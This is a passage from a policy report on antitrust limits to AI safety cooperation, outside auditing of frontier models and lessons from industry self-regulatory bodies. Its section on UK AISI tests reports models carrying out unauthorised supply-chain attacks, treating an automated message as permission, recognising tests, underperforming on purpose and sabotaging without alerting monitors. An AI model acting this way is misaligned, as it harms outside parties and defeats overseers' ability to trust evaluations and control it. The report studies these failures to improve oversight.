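| Delaying training together | Possibly illegal per se | Settling it by private contract, with no law requiring the delay |

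Warning rivals about a flaw is the safest of these. If Google discovers a jailbreak and describes it to Microsoft, Microsoft still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Customers get a safer product and lose nothing. The main danger is that the conversation moves on to other subjects, such as prices. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a price cartel that grew out of a joint effort to make detergents better for the environment. Sharing only narrow categories of information and limiting how it can be used, as the Forum does, helps prevent this.

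Agreeing on a minimum test is also fairly safe under competition law, if the test has a sound technical basis and any developer can take it. Suppose the Forum's members all agree to run the same virology test before release and publish the scores. They would still compete on everything else, and customers could compare the models more easily. But standards can keep rivals out. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with 230 new members. The association then voted 394 to 390 to reject a proposal to allow plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won. An AI test that cost $50 million to run could keep start-ups out, even if its designers did not intend it to.

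An agreed minimum standard can also become a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Developers that agree on a common safety test would be wise to state that each remains free to do more.

Agreeing to delay training is much riskier, because it limits what the companies produce. Felstead works through a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, under which all developers would pause work on similar models when one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how they arranged it:

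- If each developer decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk. Anthropic's own delay in November 2026 belongs here, provided it had no understanding with its rivals.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports another company's failure, the risk remains. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least help the companies to argue for the rule of reason.
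- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't break competition law.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to output limits when an industry can't exist without some cooperation. Sports leagues are the standard example, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. Developers would have trouble arguing that a joint pause deserves the same treatment, because they can plainly produce AI models without one. Even in sports, limits can fail under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court used it in 1984 to strike down limits on televised college football.

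OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it could run into the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to help, and that consent could make the arrangement an agreement.

So the agreements with the least legal risk also do the least to slow a race. Sharing information about flaws and running common tests can make each model safer, but neither gives a company more time unless its rivals also wait.

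### The "cartel" charge

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower race and shared limits on progress. The next day Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name" in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and decide how fast the technology moves.

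Gomez compares their plans to the history of credit ratings. In 1975, he writes, the US securities regulator gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to join them. Companies paid these agencies to rate their bonds. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

This is a good warning for anyone designing a system of AI evaluators, particularly one that the industry pays for, such as the planned SAFA. It is weaker evidence of a cartel, because the rating agencies' main fault was giving bad ratings rather than agreeing to produce less. Gomez is also an interested party, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, and its safety framework scored lowest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. But small developers have reason to worry about rules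 that their largest rivals write.

Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters on 15 September that he didn't expect to need a waiver. He cited precedents under existing law: airlines may share sensitive information for safety, and the government has said that companies may do so to defend against cyberattacks. These precedents all concern sharing information, so they offer little support for an agreement on speed. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, also reports that OpenAI supports a bill that would impose outside audits only on the top laboratories. This partly answers the complaint about small companies, although Lehane wasn't replying to Gomez directly.

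Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also present Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

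The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and supporting a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement. Lehane confirmed that the three laboratories had been working together on safety for several weeks, but they could have done so without discussing the pace of development. If courts accept a request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, companies will have less reason to ask for permission openly. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

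A lasting cartel may be unlikely anyway, for commercial reasons. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. If three laboratories slowed down and Meta didn't, they would risk losing customers to Meta.

### Guidance or an exemption

The quickest remedy would be a statement from the authorities like the one in April 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said that competition law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, partly because such a statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. Felstead thinks some exchanges between AI laboratories might fit the wording of that exemption, but Schnabel and Crane think it doesn't cover the current risks.

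Congress could also amend the research-cooperation statute, as Felstead proposes, to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review.

In July 2026 two senators and two members of the House, from both parties, introduced a broader exemption, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers six kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, theft of models and AI that dangerously improves itself. For these purposes companies could:

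- exchange information and assistance
- agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if they first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The government could also stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a hostile state catch up.

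These safeguards are substantial, but the bill's rules on delays are looser than Felstead's proposal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not have to wait for its approval. The bill sets no time limit on a delay and exempts the notices from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The bill's explicit exclusion of price-fixing and boycotts applies only to sharing information, although the requirement to act almost entirely for safety should rule out most abuses of a delay.

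Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Schnabel and Crane, who helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute, also support it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

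Miller's view seems right for sharing information about flaws and agreeing on tests, where companies mainly need guidance clear enough for their lawyers to approve the cooperation. It is much less convincing for a joint delay. Unless the law changes, companies that want a delay would do better to ask the government to require it.

### What the authorities have said

US officials have been sceptical about an exemption. On 15 September 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

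Guidance may have better prospects. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, and by July 2026 the two agencies were working on new ones (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). RAND and several other research groups have asked the agencies to cover AI safety. In November the Chamber was still asking experts whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to clarify it (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

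The EU's top competition official argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, as reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The opposing theory is that racing makes developers careless. Both could be true of different dangers. For example, competition can stop one company from gaining too much power while pushing all of them to test less.

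The president's support for the White House accord doesn't protect companies from competition law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which argued that federal officials had knowingly gone along with their scheme to keep prices up. The accord's signatories are probably safe anyway, because they promised controls and audits, and each can still train its next model whenever it likes.

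## How outsiders check what developers do

Most of what the public knows about the safety of an AI model comes from the company that sells it. Axios reported in 2026 that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. "Examine" can mean testing the model, auditing the company or certifying that it meets a standard. People often call all three an audit, which makes it hard to know what the outsiders examined.

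### Testing, auditing and certifying

- Testing a model. The evaluator gets access to a model and sets it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. The result is a description of what that model did under those conditions.
- Auditing a company. The auditor gets documents, records and time with staff, usually along with the model, and compares what the company does with what it has promised or what a rule requires. If a safety framework promises that a named executive will approve each release, the auditor looks for the last approval and asks the executive what they read before signing. The result is a conclusion, with the evidence for it and a statement of how sure the auditor is.
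- Certifying. The certifier audits the company against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. Outsiders usually see only the certificate, so its value depends on the standard.

Developers can get certificates for ordinary information security, but nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough to certify frontier safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that full auditing of frontier AI did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at even the lowest level. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and safeguards.

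### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats an ordinary customer, and whether known jailbreaks work | What the model could do without its filters, and any model the company keeps for itself |
| Fuller model access: filters off, several versions, written reasoning, sometimes the weights | The most the model can do, and signs that it is holding back | Whether customers get the same version, and how the company decides what to release |
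| Internal documents | Whether the company followed its own procedures, and past incidents | Whatever nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice, and pressure to approve a launch | Things the staff don't know or won't say |

Outsiders can assess everything they examine correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A developer has many models at once, and the best-known one may behave better than the rest. The developer can change a filter or add a tool the day after the test. It may also protect its public product well but leave its training computers poorly secured, so a thief could take the weights and run the model without safeguards.

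They propose four levels of assurance, with rough guesses at the cost:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system, reads a few documents and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. This can catch glaring gaps. It is similar to the outside testing that leading developers already allow, according to Fortune (2026).
- Level 2 takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads records of decisions and interviews staff in several departments. This can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined cover-up.
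- Level 3 lasts for years. The auditor can look at anything, and accounts for the company's computing power well enough to notice a large secret training run.
- Level 4 is continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself. It is meant to catch deliberate deception, and to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

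The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Cost is hardly an obstacle at level 2, since the pay package Meta reportedly gave one researcher in 2025 would pay for up to 200 such audits.

### Who does the checking

| Body | Type | Size | Main work |
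|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Testing models and safeguards, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Much smaller budget than AISI's | Testing models, partly with AISI |
| METR | Non-profit | About 21–50 staff | Testing how much models can do alone, reviewing companies' risk reports |
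| Apollo Research | Non-profit | About 15–20 staff | Testing for deception |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Non-profit | $7.5 million raised, $13 million sought for 14 staff | Working out how audits should be done |

The AVERI figures come from The Decoder and date from AVERI's launch in January 2026. The other figures are estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in late 2025.

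AISI is the largest of these bodies and publishes the most about its methods. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In 2024, three of four developers had not given it the access they had promised. However, anyone can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3 and found that it was behind the leading closed American models at hacking.

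Private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks, Gray Swan tries to manipulate models into misbehaving, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Eight organisations, including METR and AVERI, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards for their own work.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank trying to make outside auditing effective and universal. He used to run policy research at OpenAI, and some of AVERI's donors work at leading AI companies. These ties could create a conflict of interest, but The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

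### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI had tested the model beforehand to see whether it would stay within bounds during a hacking exercise, and published the results 25 days after the release in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

AISI had a particular reason to ask, because on 28 July its security team had noticed unusual data leaving its own systems during a routine test. In the test, AI agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reported 19 separate events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

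The September test was safer. It worked like this:

1. Other AI models simulated the whole exercise, including every computer and person in it, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.
2. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.
3. The instructions asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They didn't ask it to attack anything outside the exercise.
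4. AISI counted the runs in which the model carried out a full attack on an outside target anyway.

In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI ran fewer tests on it, and a small number of tests can miss rare attacks. For example, a model that attacks in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without attacking.

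AISI then stated more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. On the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated message told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message. Unclear instructions were therefore only part of the problem.

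By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, since ordinary coding gives a model much less reason to attack an outsider than a hacking exercise does. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test too. The main benefit of an outside evaluator may be that someone other than the developer chooses what to test.

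AISI's next test of the model family, published on 1 December, measured ability. The evaluators built a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Safeguards were again off, so AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the public product performs. Estimating the danger from that product would also require testing how well the safeguards hold.

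### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts from investors.

AI auditors have very few potential clients, which makes it harder for them to stay independent of those clients. In other industries, a common warning sign is one client providing more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, and charged them equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each.

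One remedy is for someone else to assign the auditor and pay from a pool to which all the companies contribute. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed several things:

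- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who got their assignments at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

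This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits and that a different one can make them more reliable. The experiment made the changes together, so it is less clear which of them improved the audits. Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI safety. An inspector can put a second probe in a chimney, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An oversight body could still have a second team repeat some AI audits with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

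They don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because evidence on the alternatives is limited. Besides a pool, they mention payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They want progress on this by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to companies paying their own auditors.

### Who controls access and publication

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, and one who publishes embarrassing findings may not get access to the next model. Most outside testing of frontier models takes place under confidential contracts, and the company can influence when it happens, what it covers and what the public learns. Some companies don't name their evaluators.

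Evaluators are understandably polite about the access developers give them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing, "reflected in the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". OpenAI may deserve the praise, but it also decided how deep the evaluation could go.

Standard contracts would help. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits they faced and any financial dependence on the developer. It also bars payment that depends on the result. Readers could then tell a thorough test from a brief trial of the public chatbot, but a developer could still refuse to work with evaluators who use the standard.

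If a company withholds important evidence, its financial auditor must qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one. This pressures companies to cooperate because US regulators don't accept a listed company's accounts without a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar conclusions from unexplained refusals, but a developer would lose little from a bad opinion today unless its customers or insurers cared.

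Another remedy is to put evaluators inside the company, as Anthropic has promised to do. Someone who works there with staff access can notice things that nobody thought to disclose, such as a powerful model that only employees use. Bank regulators have tried this. In 2012 a US regulator had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's offices lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important figures on those trades out of its regular reports to the regulator. Evaluators inside an AI company would need the right to search its records themselves, or they could miss similar omissions. They might also grow too friendly with the company's staff, so it would be sensible to rotate them and restrict job moves between the evaluators' organization and the company.

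### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessment of frontier AI safety in late 2025. Demand for auditors is about to grow, because the accord's signatories must hire them by the end of 2026 and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors can't keep up, companies may get quick, shallow audits that still look reassuring.

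Accreditation is the usual way to keep out bad auditors, and SAFA plans to certify some auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with extra qualifications for fields such as biosecurity, and a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

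The experience with that board suggests that stricter oversight can improve the average quality of auditors but reduce their number. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the US market in the years after the reform, and that those firms had tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed. The United States had enough other auditors to manage without them, but similar departures in AI might leave nobody to audit the smaller developers.

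It would probably be better to start with strict rules for the lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit, and looser ones for specialists. A virologist could then judge a biology test without first qualifying as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. They note that a cheaper measure, making lead auditors personally sign their findings, has improved results in financial auditing.

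### Models that recognise a test

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that a Volkswagen diesel car driven on ordinary roads emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The car had passed its laboratory test because its software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on.

AI models can often work out for themselves that they are in a test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect one. AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators.

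A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. AISI accepts that the latter may explain some of Astra's attacks. A model can also do badly on purpose to hide its abilities. OpenAI says Astra could do this without being detected when instructed to. That doesn't mean Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a low score on a dangerous ability less reassuring.

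Better simulations will help only up to a point, because hacking tests are most realistic on the real internet. AISI's July incident shows why evaluators can't simply go back to testing there.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added emissions tests on public roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check what models do in ordinary use. OpenAI already monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, and evaluators inside the company could examine a sample of those records, with protection for customers' privacy. The sample would have to include records that OpenAI's monitoring system had not flagged, because in OpenAI's tests Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors when instructed to try.

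## How self-regulatory bodies work, and the one planned for AI

An auditor can find that a company has broken a rule, but someone has to write the rule and act on the finding. Several industries have set up their own bodies to do both. Some worked very well, and at least one seems to have made part of the problem worse. The differences between them are a good guide to what the bodies planned for AI will need.

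### Chemicals: codes that nobody inspected

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public lost trust in chemical companies, including those that had never had a serious accident. In 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had begun three years earlier. Every member had to agree to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But each company judged its own progress, and for years the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

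Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US plants must report how much of each toxic chemical they release, so they could compare members with non-members. They took figures for about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after the programme began they cleaned up more slowly than companies outside it.

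This doesn't quite prove that Responsible Care failed, because dirty companies may find it harder to improve with or without a programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for pressures that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise have affected a particular plant's pollution, and used these to separate the effect of joining from existing differences. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of normal progress.

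Free-riding probably explains much of the failure. Suppose a company spends $10 million on safety, and this saves the whole industry $60 million in lost trust, shared equally. The company gets back $0.6 million if the industry has 100 companies and $20 million if it has three, so the spending pays for itself only in the smaller industry. A chemical company could benefit from the reputation of Responsible Care while leaving the spending to others. Members may even have done worse than outsiders because membership eased some of the public pressure on them.

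The programme's one success was in reducing accidents. In a companion paper, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that it prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's plant, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady pollution. So the codes seem to have worked where following them was also in the company's interest.

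The association changed the rules in the 2000s. Members now have to hire outside auditors every three years to certify how they manage safety and the environment, at headquarters and at a sample of plants. They also publish performance figures. These changes fixed the most obvious flaw, but both pollution studies end before they took effect, and there is much less evidence on what certification achieved. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate covers a company's management system, not its results.

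### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All of them belong to it. It works roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends some two weeks at a plant. Many of them run or maintain reactors for other companies. They watch people at work as well as reading records.
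2. INPO discusses the weaknesses with the plant's managers and rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5.
3. The company's chief executive hears the rating in private, and the heads of the other companies learn it at a yearly meeting. The public doesn't.
4. The industry's own insurer, which the operators own jointly, requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
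5. Weak plants get more visits, and experts from better ones come to help.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public against every plant. A chief executive with a bad rating therefore had to face a room of other executives whose businesses he was endangering.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and the top two executives left within months. INPO had better information about the plant than the regulator did, but the company took INPO seriously only after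 the regulator had ordered the shutdown.

In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. It's hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, many plants passed to owners who earned more if the reactors ran without interruption. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this change and mergers between operators raised plants' operating performance by about 10%.

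Peer inspections can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed the damage in time.

### Aviation: reports without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

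The FAA responded with a reporting system for near misses, which opened in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. A newer programme combines such reports with flight data from many airlines, and the non-profit MITRE holds the data so that no airline can study a rival's mistakes.

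A joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA used data like these to choose safety improvements. The team credits its work with much of the 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. Better equipment, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground, would have reduced the risk anyway, though the team helped spread the equipment.

Shared data help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they came very close. The FAA could have found the same pattern before the crash.

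### Finance: a private body with public power

FINRA, which several AI proposals copy, has far more power than any of these. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) makes the most detailed case for copying it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

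FINRA makes rules in two ways. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine members, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers.

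The system has sometimes failed badly. Nasdaq share prices used to move in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which the dealers largely ran, had not stopped it. Thomas notes that the SEC afterwards required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

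Bernard Madoff, who had chaired Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from inside a member firm until 2008. The SEC missed it too, despite several warnings. Ordinary misconduct is also fairly common. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of it. Of those who lost their jobs as a result, 44% were working in the industry again within a year. The data came from a public FINRA database, so customers could have looked up their advisers.

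### What separated success from failure

Five conditions seem to matter most:

1. Competent outsiders inspect the members. Responsible Care lacked this when pollution got worse, and INPO had it from early on.
2. A poor result costs more than putting the problem right. The cost can be a fine, a higher premium or a humiliating meeting with one's peers.
3. Companies can't easily stay out. A broker has to join FINRA, and a nuclear operator needs INPO to get its insurance.
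4. Members suffer when one of them fails. Nuclear operators did. The Nasdaq dealers all gained from wide price gaps, so none of them had a reason to complain, and FINRA's predecessor had little reason to look.
5. A government regulator can step in when the body doesn't act, as happened at Peach Bottom.

One lesson from aviation is that punishing people for what they report will stop them reporting. A self-regulatory body therefore needs to treat an honest report differently from a breach that an inspector discovers.

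The sample of industries is small, and INPO met all five conditions at once, so we can't tell which condition mattered most. Strong regulators may also produce both good self-regulation and good safety, in which case we would be crediting the industry body with some of the regulator's work. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that voluntary initiatives can do an important job. But they chose two industries where such initiatives had helped, so their study can't show how often these initiatives fail. The chemical studies are better evidence on that, because they compared members with non-members.

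INPO's link with an insurer may also be harder to copy for AI than it looks. Thomas points out that the private insurers of US nuclear plants offer liability policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on one commercial aircraft. The government has to provide further cover above that, and AI insurers would face the same limit.

### The White House accord

Six company leaders signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Trump published it on his own social network, with one page of text and one of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. The accord's starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its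 own technology safely", and the signatories don't promise to check each other.

Each company is to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in full:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and after release. This covers areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack into systems in ways it didn't intend.
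2. An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. It assesses the same controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members. It hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement closely resembles the way US-listed companies have had to control their accounts since the Enron scandal. They too have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from all of them. But the law on accounts is much stricter. A chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to ten years, or 20 if the act was wilful. The accord does not require executives to certify anything and states no penalty for companies that ignore it.

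The board committee may be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives could also ignore an internal team that reports only to them. If the team also reports to independent directors, it can take its warnings to them, though this helps only if the directors understand the warnings.

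The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and good practice. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. One of its vice-chairmen is Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. The White House then published these deadlines, according to Stan:

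| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
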